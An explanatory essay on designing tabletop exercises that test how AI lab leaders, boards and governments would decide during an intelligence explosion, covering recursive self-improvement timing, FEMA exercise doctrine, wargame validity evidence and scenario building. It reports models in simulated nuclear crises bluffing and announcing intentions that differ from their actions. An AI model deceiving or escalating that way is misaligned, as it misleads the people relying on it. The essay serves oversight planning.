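# Tabletop exercises for an intelligence explosion: testing the decisions of lab leadership, boards and governments

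## What an intelligence explosion is and what a tabletop exercise is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems build AI systems that are even better at building AI, and this repeats, so that capability grows far faster than it did when people did the work. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which the people who would have to manage an emergency work through an invented one. On 7 May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a research agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its in-house group for studying the effects of AI on society. In one item, Anthropic asks, "How do we run a 'fire drill' for an intelligence explosion?" and calls for a tabletop exercise that "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments" (Anthropic, 2026).

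The word "actually" matters because getting executives and officials to talk about runaway AI is much easier than learning from the talk how they would decide. Their decisions would depend on questions that Anthropic lists as open in neighbouring agenda items: how to measure the speed of AI research well enough to get early warning, at what points anyone could slow an explosion down, and whether companies or governments should hold that power. Players in an exercise would run into these questions within the first hour. A chief executive cannot sensibly order a slowdown without knowing what to slow and whether they have the authority to order it.

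### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The term "intelligence explosion" goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that some quotations omit.

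Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written of an "explosion" that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a more concrete route, in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever moved, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not.

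The date was badly wrong, which exposes a gap in Good's argument but does not refute it. His reasoning shows that one machine could design a better one, but not how quickly this would happen. An explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one quicker. Suppose an AI system needs twelve months to produce its successor, and every later generation needs half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. More generally, if the first round takes a time T and each later round takes a fraction r of the time of the previous one, the total approaches T/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. If r equals 1, the system in this example produces one new generation a year indefinitely, and there is no explosion. If good ideas get harder to find and r is greater than 1, progress slows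 down. Computation takes time, so real rounds cannot shrink to nothing, and the formula describes a tendency rather than a literal forecast.

Recursive self-improvement is the name for the process that would drive all this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that it has not happened yet and is not inevitable. The loop would close by degrees:

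1. Researchers at a lab use an AI model to write code and run experiments for the next model.
2. The next model arrives sooner, or turns out better, than it would have without that help.
3. The lab sets the new model to the same work, where it does a larger share with less direction.
4. At some point a model does all of it, including the choice of what to try, and people only check the results or watch.

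Labs are well into this sequence. In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, though people still chose most of the goals. The two terms mean different things, because a loop with no people in it could run slowly if computing power were scarce, and development could speed up dramatically while people still did a few of the jobs.

Those few jobs can limit the pace of the whole process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If a fraction p of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − p) + p/s). If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Anthropic reports that it has already met this effect, as engineers struggled to review code as fast as Claude produced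 it. A lab under competitive pressure therefore has a constant reason to remove people from the remaining steps, which are the steps where someone could notice a problem.

Experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen and how fast it would be. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who heads the institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself, unaided, by the end of 2028. Axios also pointed out that such warnings suit the brand of a company that sells itself as the responsible lab. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that recent gains come mostly from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that choosing a research direction is not such a task. It cites an experiment in which AI agents took on questions from unpublished human papers.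 The agents could do the engineering, but they ignored feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. That is a real weakness, but the experiment could only test the agents of mid-2026 and is poor evidence about their successors. An exercise is worth planning even while this dispute is unsettled, because an explosion is possible and might leave little time to make decisions.

### Seven kinds of exercise

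Emergency managers have standard terms for types of exercise, and the Anthropic question mixes two of them. The standard American source is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters. It sorts exercises into seven classes. People talk in four of them (seminar, workshop, tabletop and game) and act in real time in the other three (drill, functional exercise and full-scale exercise). The doctrine is still in use. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA wants to renew its standard reporting forms, which state, local and tribal governments must file under some of its grants.

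The right-hand column below is an illustration and not part of the doctrine. A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model.

| Class | What people do | What it could look like at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presenters explain plans, powers and procedures | Lawyers brief the directors on who may halt a training run |
| Workshop | Write something together, such as a plan or a policy | Staff draft the procedure for halting one |
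| Tabletop | Talk through the problems in a scenario with a facilitator | Executives discuss evidence that research has suddenly sped up |
| Game | Make moves under rules, usually in teams, and face the consequences | Two labs and a government respond to each other's choices |
| Drill | Carry out a single procedure, which evaluators measure against a standard | On-call engineers cut off a model's access to its computers, against the clock |
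| Functional exercise | Manage a simulated crisis in real time, without moving real resources | The crisis team handles a day of incoming messages at its own desks |
| Full-scale exercise | Respond jointly with other organisations, using real people and equipment | A lab, its cloud provider and an agency shut down a test cluster together |

A fire drill is a drill in this sense. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* gives evacuation as an example and requires that clear plans and procedures be in place beforehand and that people know them. An office worker in a fire drill has nothing to decide. The alarm rings, everyone takes the stairs, and a warden at the assembly point times the evacuation. If the building takes nine minutes to empty and the standard is five, the warden has found a fault.

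Nobody can run the equivalent of a fire drill for an intelligence explosion as a whole, because there is no agreed signal to act and no agreed response. Anthropic writes that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A fire warden knows the equivalent answers before the alarm sounds. Where those answers are missing, a tabletop exercise can examine how players interpret ambiguous evidence, who they believe has the authority to act and what they are prepared to give up. FEMA describes the purpose of a tabletop as finding strengths and weaknesses in plans and changing how people see them, and tells organisers to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". This makes players franker, but it is hard to reconcile with using the exercise as a test, since a test must be possible to fail.

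Still, the two forms belong in one programme. If a tabletop shows that nobody knows who may halt a training run, participants in a workshop can write the rule, and a drill can then test whether the night shift can carry it out. FEMA recommends this kind of progression, with increasingly complex exercises tied to the same priorities, though not always in a fixed order. Some narrow tasks can be drilled right away, such as revoking a model's credentials or reaching a quorum of directors on a Sunday.

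In the basic tabletop exercise that FEMA describes, the scenario stays constant and the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced form, new messages change the situation during play, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. Only the advanced form suits an intelligence explosion, which is hard to manage because the situation keeps changing. If the exercise also has a rival lab with its own team and rules for determining who gets ahead, it is a game by FEMA's definitions.

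Practitioners do not strictly separate games from tabletops. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run two-hour exercises on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its report *Infinite Potential* calls them "games", while Girven, a member of the team behind them, calls the format a "tabletop". The label matters less than whether the organisers know what they want to find out. A security researcher quoted in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* complained that many companies hold tabletops only because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

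### The parts of an exercise, and the three groups

Most exercises have the same basic parts under different names. The players are the people whose decisions the organisers want to examine, acting in their own jobs or in assigned roles. The control team runs the event by keeping time, playing anyone who is absent (such as a journalist or a foreign ministry) and deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator does much of this. FEMA also recommends having separate evaluators, who watch and take notes.

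The control team steers the exercise with injects, which are pieces of news or evidence given to particular players at particular moments. An inject might be a chart of research speed, a resignation letter or a call from a senator. FEMA's larger exercises keep injects on a master list, which records each one's scenario time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and objective. Writing down the expected response in advance lets evaluators compare it with what the players did. The list can also include contingency injects, which are used when players fail to do something the rest of the exercise depends on. These need care when the exercise tests judgement. If executives overlook a warning and the control team keeps sending plainer ones until they react, the notes should record how many it took.

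Games, and tabletops that borrow from them, proceed in turns. Each turn is a round of play that represents a set period of scenario time, so forty minutes in the room might represent a month at the lab. Immediately after the exercise, the players discuss what went well and badly, which FEMA calls a hotwash. The evaluators also write an after-action report, which mainly compares what happened with what should have happened under existing plans and tries to trace each difference to its cause. An accompanying improvement plan lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline.

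*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI already has teams work through possible scenarios. Anthropic's question is broader than one company's staff and involves three groups with different powers. Lab leadership controls the computers, staff and models, so it decides which training runs start or stop and who may use a new system. A board controls the leadership because it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and can insist on approving the largest decisions itself. Governments control the law and its enforcement, though Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is still proposing that they receive legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

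## What makes an exercise a test of decisions

Suppose an AI lab brings its chief executive, two directors and a government official together for a day and shows them evidence that AI research has suddenly sped up. The organisers might want to teach the players about the problem, explore what could happen next, rehearse a plan, or test how the group decides. Most organisers would like to do all four, but one event is unlikely to achieve them all because each purpose calls for a different response when the players make a mistake.

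Say the lab's safety team sends in a chart that ought to alarm the executives, and they move on to the next item. What the control team should do about it depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What the organisers want to know | What they do about the missed chart | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Whether players understand the problem | Stop play and explain the chart | Players leave knowing more |
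| Exploring | What could happen | Follow the consequences of missing it | A possibility that nobody had considered |
| Rehearsing a plan | Whether players can carry out the written steps | Go back and run the step again | Players get faster and surer |
| Testing | Whether players' decisions are good enough | Keep quiet and write it down | A finding that could have gone either way |

People who run wargames, in which players act out an imagined conflict, already distinguish games that educate players from games that answer a research question (Panda and Reddie, 2026, *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*). Some research games explore a new problem once or twice, while others run many times so that researchers can generalise. The purpose changes the design. A designer who wants players to come away more worried that conventional fighting could turn nuclear might build a very different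 game from a scholar who wants to find out how cyber attacks affect the risk of nuclear use (Tecott, 2022, *Article Review 157*).

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies and advises organisers to choose one main aim early, because the scenario, questions and evaluation all depend on it. But most of the exercises in those studies had several aims, and few measured players against fixed indicators.

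An exercise about an intelligence explosion is especially likely to turn into a lesson, because most directors and officials know little about the subject. If an expert spends the morning explaining why runaway AI research is dangerous and the players order a slowdown in the afternoon, nobody can tell whether they thought a slowdown was right or were deferring to the expert. It is better to teach the subject some weeks before the exercise.

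### Four conditions for a test

An exercise is a test of decisions if it meets four conditions:

- The players hold the relevant decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to make a decision and have others carry it out, or they are the deputies who would use those rights if the holders were away.
- Somebody writes down before play what the players would have to do for their conduct to count as good enough.
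- Observers who are not playing record what the players do.
- The players can fail, and the organisers are prepared to report it if they do.

Writing the standard first is the hardest of these. Evaluators who set it afterwards will tend to fit it to the decisions they saw, especially if they work for the person they are grading. But nobody knows what the right decision in an intelligence explosion would be. Halting a training run on a false alarm could let a less careful rival take the lead, and ignoring a true alarm could be far worse. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a military crisis game deliberately built so that no choice, including doing nothing, was best. A good scenario for a lab would probably have the same property.

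In that case the standard has to cover how the players decide. Evaluators could require the players to establish within the first hour who may halt the training run, and to confirm this with that person. They could also require the players to ask for at least one piece of evidence that might show the warning to be false. A group could fail either requirement regardless of what it decides.

The control team can also accidentally make failure impossible. Tecott warns that the people who rule on players' moves often work in a hurry and have their own goals, and that they sometimes push a game in the direction they want. A facilitator can also steer players by repeatedly asking "has anyone thought about the board?" Chambers and colleagues suggest that facilitators hold back when the aim is to see how players perform without help.

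Players can still fail in FEMA's "no-fault environment" if evaluators record faults against arrangements rather than people. For example, an evaluator can record that the rules name no one who can act while the chief executive is on a plane, without accusing any player. Some faults are personal, such as a chief executive who will not listen to the head of safety. An organiser who has promised a no-fault exercise will find these hard to record, and should decide beforehand who would read about them.

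Real events will meet these conditions only partly, and what they can test depends on which parts are missing.

When an adviser plays the chief executive, the exercise is a useful test of a deputy if the adviser would take over in an emergency. Otherwise the adviser is guessing what the chief executive would do. The organisers can still learn something by showing the chief executive the transcript a week later and asking what they would have done differently. But they learn little about how the chief executive decides under pressure. The exercise also provides weaker evidence about the other players, because a director who happily contradicts an adviser may never contradict the chief executive.

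**The players helped to write the scenario.** Organisers need insiders' help, because a realistic scenario uses the lab's own dashboards, job titles and habits. But if the head of research wrote the event in which research speed jumps suspiciously, the exercise cannot test whether they would notice the jump. It might still test whether the group can agree on what to do. The simplest remedy is to get the facts from players and have someone who will not play write the events and choose their timing.

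If the players have known the date for two months, the exercise can test their judgement but not their availability, because they have cleared their diaries. An unannounced ten-minute telephone call on a Sunday would test availability.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who designed crisis games for the US government in the early 1960s and later won a Nobel prize, described a more general difficulty. In a 1987 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he asked what games offer that careful analysis does not. He answered with what he called an impossibility theorem, which says that however rigorous or imaginative a person is, they cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Another player can make a move that person would never have thought of, simply because they want something different.

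This is a good reason to have a separate team play a rival lab or a foreign government instead of scripting its actions. It also limits what any standard can contain, since the person who writes the standard cannot list those things either. Organizers can address this by running an exploratory game first and adding its surprises to the standard for a later test. For example, if the team playing the rival lab offers to merge with the players' lab and nobody knows who is allowed to reply, the next exercise can test whether somebody does.

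Schelling also liked games because players can try out policies they would not want to be responsible for proposing, and can mock their own government's views while playing somebody else. That freedom helps people explore options but makes it harder to test their decisions, because a finance chief who says "shut it all down" to see what happens has not shown what they would really do.

### The case for testing

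The time of executives and ministers is expensive, and a test may embarrass them, so organisers need an argument for it. The argument has three premises:

1. If an intelligence explosion comes, a few people will make the most important decisions, and they will have to make them quickly.
2. The way these people behave in an exercise tells us something about how they would behave in the crisis.
3. Labs, boards and governments can mend the faults that an exercise reveals.

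If all of this is true, a test can find serious faults while there is still time to address them.

The claim that few people will decide is plausible because authority over a lab's computers and models is concentrated in its leadership. The claim about speed follows from the definition of an intelligence explosion. If rounds of improvement took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as in the earlier example, a board that meets quarterly would meet four times during the first round, twice during the second, once during the third and possibly not at all during the fourth. Governments have handled crises at that sort of pace with very small groups. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's Executive Committee in the Cuban missile crisis come to 43 hours of meetings.

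Testing chief executives is useful because somebody has to sign the order to start or stop a large training run, and the more pressure that person is under, the more useful it is to know how they respond to it. A sceptic could object that chief executives are the wrong people to test, since they mostly ratify what competitors, investors and their own engineers have already made inevitable. The objection has some merit, and it is a reason to include the staff who decide which charts reach the chief executive, and a team that plays the competition. If the explosion turns out to be slow, leaving time for ordinary meetings, the exercise will have wasted a few days of some busy people's time, but being unprepared for a fast one would be much worse.

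### Whether play resembles a crisis

The value of an exercise as a test of decisions depends largely on whether people behave in play as they would in a crisis, and experts have long argued about this. In 1964, Schelling and his colleagues Robert Levine and William Jones debated the merits of crisis games through RAND's internal mail. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because the issues still seemed relevant. They are still relevant today. A research proposal on the site *wargaming research* says that tens of millions of dollars are spent on wargames each year and that the basis for drawing knowledge from them is poorly understood.

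The obvious objection is that nothing is at stake in an exercise. An executive can halt a pretend training run without losing money or facing angry investors, or let it continue without endangering anyone.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games are a good way to study rare events. They define a wargame by its human players, immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. The definition does not require a war, and they suggest that researchers could use such games to study natural disasters or business. They give four reasons to expect games to have more ecological validity than surveys, meaning that behaviour under test conditions more closely matches behaviour in the real world: games absorb people more, elite players resemble real decision-makers, players interact as real groups do, and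 players face the consequences of their own choices.

Tecott replies that being better than a survey is not a demanding standard. A game can beat a survey on all four counts and still be a poor guide to what leaders would do with millions of lives at risk. Tecott adds that behaviour in one scenario may not carry over to another, and that people are bad at playing the role of their adversaries. Arguments about a game's design cannot settle these objections, so it helps to look at cases where researchers could compare play with something else.

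The closest thing to a record of how leaders play such games comes from the Cold War. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior officials and officers faced crises that could have turned nuclear. The players generally avoided using nuclear weapons, as real presidents did. Their reasons included fear of retaliation in twelve games, the military uselessness of nuclear weapons in nine, the country's reputation in eight, ethics in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

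The match between the games and history is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that the published descriptions of most scenarios are only a few words long. One is described only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons, and we learn nothing from their restraint. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable.

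Ludvik does think the games were realistic enough to support some conclusions, and quotes John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games. McNaughton said during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was unusually well placed to judge, but this is one person's impression.

The same records show that the choice of players matters. Senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Professional background may matter too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) uses archives to reconstruct RAND's games of the 1950s, in which mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists were restrained. The two groups played differently designed games, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, an organiser who gives the role of chief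 executive to whoever is available should expect different decisions from those a real chief executive would make.

Role-playing experiments allow a more direct check, because the researchers know how the real case ended. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) asked three groups to predict what the parties to six real conflicts had decided: game theorists, students who just thought about the question, and students who acted out the dealings between the parties. The role-players' predictions were the most accurate.

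*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended this to eight conflicts. Game theorists were right in 31% of 102 forecasts, students using their own judgement in 32% of 357, and role-players in 62% of 105. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2020) gives a similar result for five real situations. Role-players were right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided experts in 16% of 172.

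These numbers are less reliable than the hundreds of forecasts suggest. There were only eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, and all the forecasts about one conflict depend on the same outcome. None of the conflicts resembled an intelligence explosion. But the gap is large, and for organisers it means that asking a room of experts what a rival lab would do is a poor way to find out. Having people play the rival is probably better. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* also compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, and found that neither group did much better than guessing.

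If students can act out a conflict well enough to predict how it ended, forecasting may not require a real chief executive to take part. Testing decisions does require it, because the aim is to learn about the particular people involved and the arrangements around them. For example, a student playing the chief executive cannot reveal that the real one wrongly believes the board must approve a shutdown.

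An exercise can also be worth running when it only loosely resembles a crisis, because failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. Suppose a lab's decision-making is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound group passes the exercise 90% of the time, and a faulty one passes 60% of the time because it is under little pressure. A pass then raises the probability that the group is sound from 50% to 60%, while a failure raises the probability that it is faulty from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for easy tests in general. For example, a group that cannot work out who is in charge during a calm exercise is unlikely to manage it in an emergency.

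The main exception is a group that fails because it did not take the exercise seriously. Observers can often spot this, and the debrief is the right time to ask the group about it.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Health services have tried to find out whether exercises help in a real emergency. This is hard to study because emergencies are rare and seldom follow soon after an exercise on the same subject, though one did in Manchester in 2017. On 22 March, Exercise Elsa brought together 108 health workers, mostly commanders, for a one-day tabletop about an incident with around 400 casualties. A week later, hospitals and ambulance crews ran Exercise Socrates in real time, simulating a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and sending 116 to hospital.

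For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had recently taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher than the 50 who had not, with an average of 3.61 against 3.06, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They did not rate their own response significantly higher (4.06 against 3.94), and the two groups' ratings of command, communication and equipment did not differ significantly.

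The interviews are more favourable. A surgeon's team kept operating space free for head injuries because of something they had learned in Socrates. Staff had fixed a problem with blood supplies. The health service used a new plan for distributing casualties between hospitals, and one responder thought nobody would have dared use it without the exercise.

These results are good evidence that the exercises helped in some specific ways. Skryabina and colleagues call them strong objective evidence that the exercises improved the response, but "objective" is too strong, because the results consist of what volunteers said about themselves months later. Nobody compared the treatment patients received. However, the survey may understate the benefit, because staff who had missed the exercises were working alongside colleagues who had attended.

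Acting out a scenario seems to have stayed with people better than talking one through, which should worry anyone planning a tabletop. Of the 28 respondents who had been at Socrates, which was acted out, 24 said that it made a difference to their response. Only 5 of the 13 who had been at Elsa, which was a discussion, said the same. But the numbers are tiny, eight people attended both, and commanders and nurses need different things from an exercise.

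Chambers and colleagues describe the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research, and only 6 of the 15 studies they reviewed reported enough detail to satisfy more than half of the review's quality criteria. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that too little research has been done to know whether the usual ways of assessing exercises work.

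It is easier to show that organisations can fix faults between exercises. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each took part in two full-scale simulations, at least four months apart, of a road accident or terrorist attack with about fifty casualties. Four assessors checked what staff did against a list of expected actions. The pharmacies completed 69% of these actions the first time and 84% the second, and the time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Three of the four had no disaster plan until the first simulation prompted them to write one.

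There was no comparison group, so some of that improvement may come from familiarity with simulations. But being able to gather a crisis team in five minutes is a real improvement, and a lab's leadership could improve in the same way.

An exercise can be useful even if the fault it reveals is never corrected. The faults that matter most in an intelligence explosion are hard to correct. It is easy to update a telephone list, but much harder to change a chief executive's conviction that pausing means losing to a competitor, or to remedy a government's lack of legal power to intervene. Organisations also leave many easy faults uncorrected, as the record in other fields shows. But if an exercise shows that a chief executive will not stop whatever the evidence, the board can give the decision to somebody else or agree in advance on a trigger that takes it out of the chief executive's hands. The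 board has less reason to do either if it has never seen the chief executive under that pressure.

### Language models as stand-in players

Senior people can spare a day at most, and one game gives only one result. Language models could take their place and play hundreds of games overnight. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used a similar approach for a war over Taiwan in 2030. It gave a single model control of both sides, supplied it with material from a tabletop exercise with human players, and generated hundreds of possible courses for the conflict. Schelling's argument counts against this design, because he held that a game's surprises come from an opponent with a separate point of view, and a model playing both sides has no such opponent.

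Lamparth and colleagues made the most careful comparison of language models with people, using models that are now outdated. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had each team advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Teams chose from 21 actions over two moves. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of six with backgrounds like those of the human players, running 80 games in each set-up.

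GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing that the rates were equal. The newer models were no closer to the experts on this measure, and all three models differed from the experts systematically. In the second move, for instance, every model was more likely than the experts to increase weapons production.

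For a test of decisions, two other findings are more damaging. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when told to discuss the matter until they reached agreement, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The players' described characters also made no statistically significant difference to the decisions, even when the researchers described whole teams as strict pacifists and then as aggressive sociopaths. A model with that limitation cannot stand in for a particular chief executive, let alone for a board whose members disagree. Better models may well have improved the dialogue, as Lamparth and colleagues expected, but someone would have to repeat the comparison with people to know whether the decisions have improved too.

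Payne's tournament of February 2026 used newer models, though labs have since replaced these too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it sophisticated. They bluffed, and they built reputations and exploited them.

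The models also never chose any of the eight options for conceding something, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest thing any model did was return to its starting position, in about 7% of its choices. If a lab used such models to rehearse an intelligence explosion, it might conclude that no company would ever pause while a rival carried on, but that alarming result could be entirely an artefact of using these models as players.

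The models behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its typical peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios could be responsible. These games provide no evidence about human players, but organisers can still take the simple precaution of not telling players which turn is the last.

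Payne presents these results as a study of machine psychology and thinks that simulations with models can help strategists only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Panda and Reddie go further and call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because a wargame exists to study human judgement. They suspect that the models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to fight, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Even if that explanation is wrong, their main point holds for an exercise with a lab's leadership, because having a model play the chief executive teaches the organisers about the model and not about human judgement.

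That knowledge is useful in itself if executives would ask a model for advice during the crisis. Models can also help a great deal with exercises played by humans. Panda and Reddie suggest having them draft injects, prepare answers to players' likely questions, look for contradictions in the scenario and search the transcripts for moments when a player's stated reasons did not fit the decision. An organiser who has only one day of a chief executive's time could first run the scenario twenty times with models to find its flaws.

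## How to build the scenario

The writer of a scenario has to decide how fast events move before anyone can check it for flaws. For a flood exercise, the writer can ask a hydrologist how long the water takes to travel down the river, but nobody has comparable knowledge about an intelligence explosion. The writer therefore has to pick a speed and be ready to defend it to a chief executive who finds it absurd.

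### Setting the clock

A convenient unit is a former year of progress, the amount AI improved in twelve months when people did nearly all the research. If research now runs at s times its old pace, a former year of progress takes 12/s months. Suppose each such step multiplies the pace by g. The steps then take 12/s months, 12/(sg) months, 12/(sg²) months and so on, which is the series behind Good's argument again. If g is greater than 1, the total approaches 12g/(s(g − 1)) months.

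The table gives the length of each step in months when s = 2. It is an illustration and not a forecast.

| Step | g = 2 | g = 1.2 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| Sum of all steps | 12 | 36 | No limit |

With g = 2, the whole explosion takes less than a year, and with g = 1.2 it takes three years. With g = 0.8, each step takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion, and by the fifth step research is slower than it was before the speed-up.

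Some evidence supports the choice of s = 2. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's pace at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The choice of g is close to guesswork. METR has also published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could sustain its own acceleration, that is, whether g is above 1.

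Unfortunately, g affects the total more than s does. Raising s from 1.3 to 3 while g stays at 2 cuts the total from about 18 months to 8. Lowering g from 2 to 1.2 while s stays at 2 triples the total. If an organiser has time to debate only one of the two with the experts, it should be g.

The three cases also look much the same for most of the first year. If the pace is steady within each step, after nine months research has covered what used to take 2.0 years with g = 2, 1.6 years with g = 1.2 and 1.4 years with g = 0.8. Players could not tell these cases apart using an estimate as uncertain as METR's. After eleven months the figures are 3.7, 2.0 and 1.7, and the explosion is easy to identify, but the fast scenario has only a month left to run. The hardest decision in the exercise probably belongs around month nine, when the players have to act without knowing g.

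It is simplest to make each turn one step long, so that forty minutes in the room represent six months at first and eleven days by the fifth turn. The control team announces the date at the start of every turn and keeps a list of how long each order takes to carry out. Suppose moving the most capable model to a more secure data centre takes three months. If the players order the move at the start of the second turn, it is complete by the end of that turn. If they wait until the third, it will not be complete until at least two turns later. A legal duty to report something within days takes up little of a six-month turn, but can take up most of a later one.

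### What the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the formula with g = 2 produces infinitely many years of progress by month twelve, which is impossible. It leaves out at least three things that could slow a real lab down:

- **Computing power.** Anthropic's own description of full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder reports it, has computing power as the only limit on the pace. That is a large exception, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.
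- **Experiments.** A training run that takes six weeks still takes six weeks when an AI system designed it.
- **Data.** Some information only comes from waiting, such as how millions of customers use a product over several months.

The writer can represent all of these crudely by setting a minimum length for each step. If no step can take less than a month, the steps in the fast scenario last 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on, and research levels off at twelve times its old pace. At that pace a lab will still move faster than almost any committee can respond, so the organisers can run the exercise without settling whether the explosion has a ceiling.

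The evidence on real bottlenecks is thin. METR saw no sign of a limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months. It changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and was not confident in its final view. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. A control team can use this uncertainty, for example by having the head of infrastructure report in the third turn that experiments are queueing for chips. Some players will conclude that the danger has passed, and the evaluators should note whether anyone asks how long the queue will last.

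"A year's worth of progress at the old pace" is abstract to a government official, so each step of the scenario needs to describe what the newest model can now do and which jobs at the lab people no longer do. The writer should write these descriptions beforehand. Otherwise the control team will invent them under pressure and drift towards whatever makes the exercise more exciting.

### Evidence that points both ways

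In the autumn of 2026, the labs and their evaluators published several measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and the results appear to contradict each other. With the names changed, they would make good injects for a scenario that needs ambiguous evidence.

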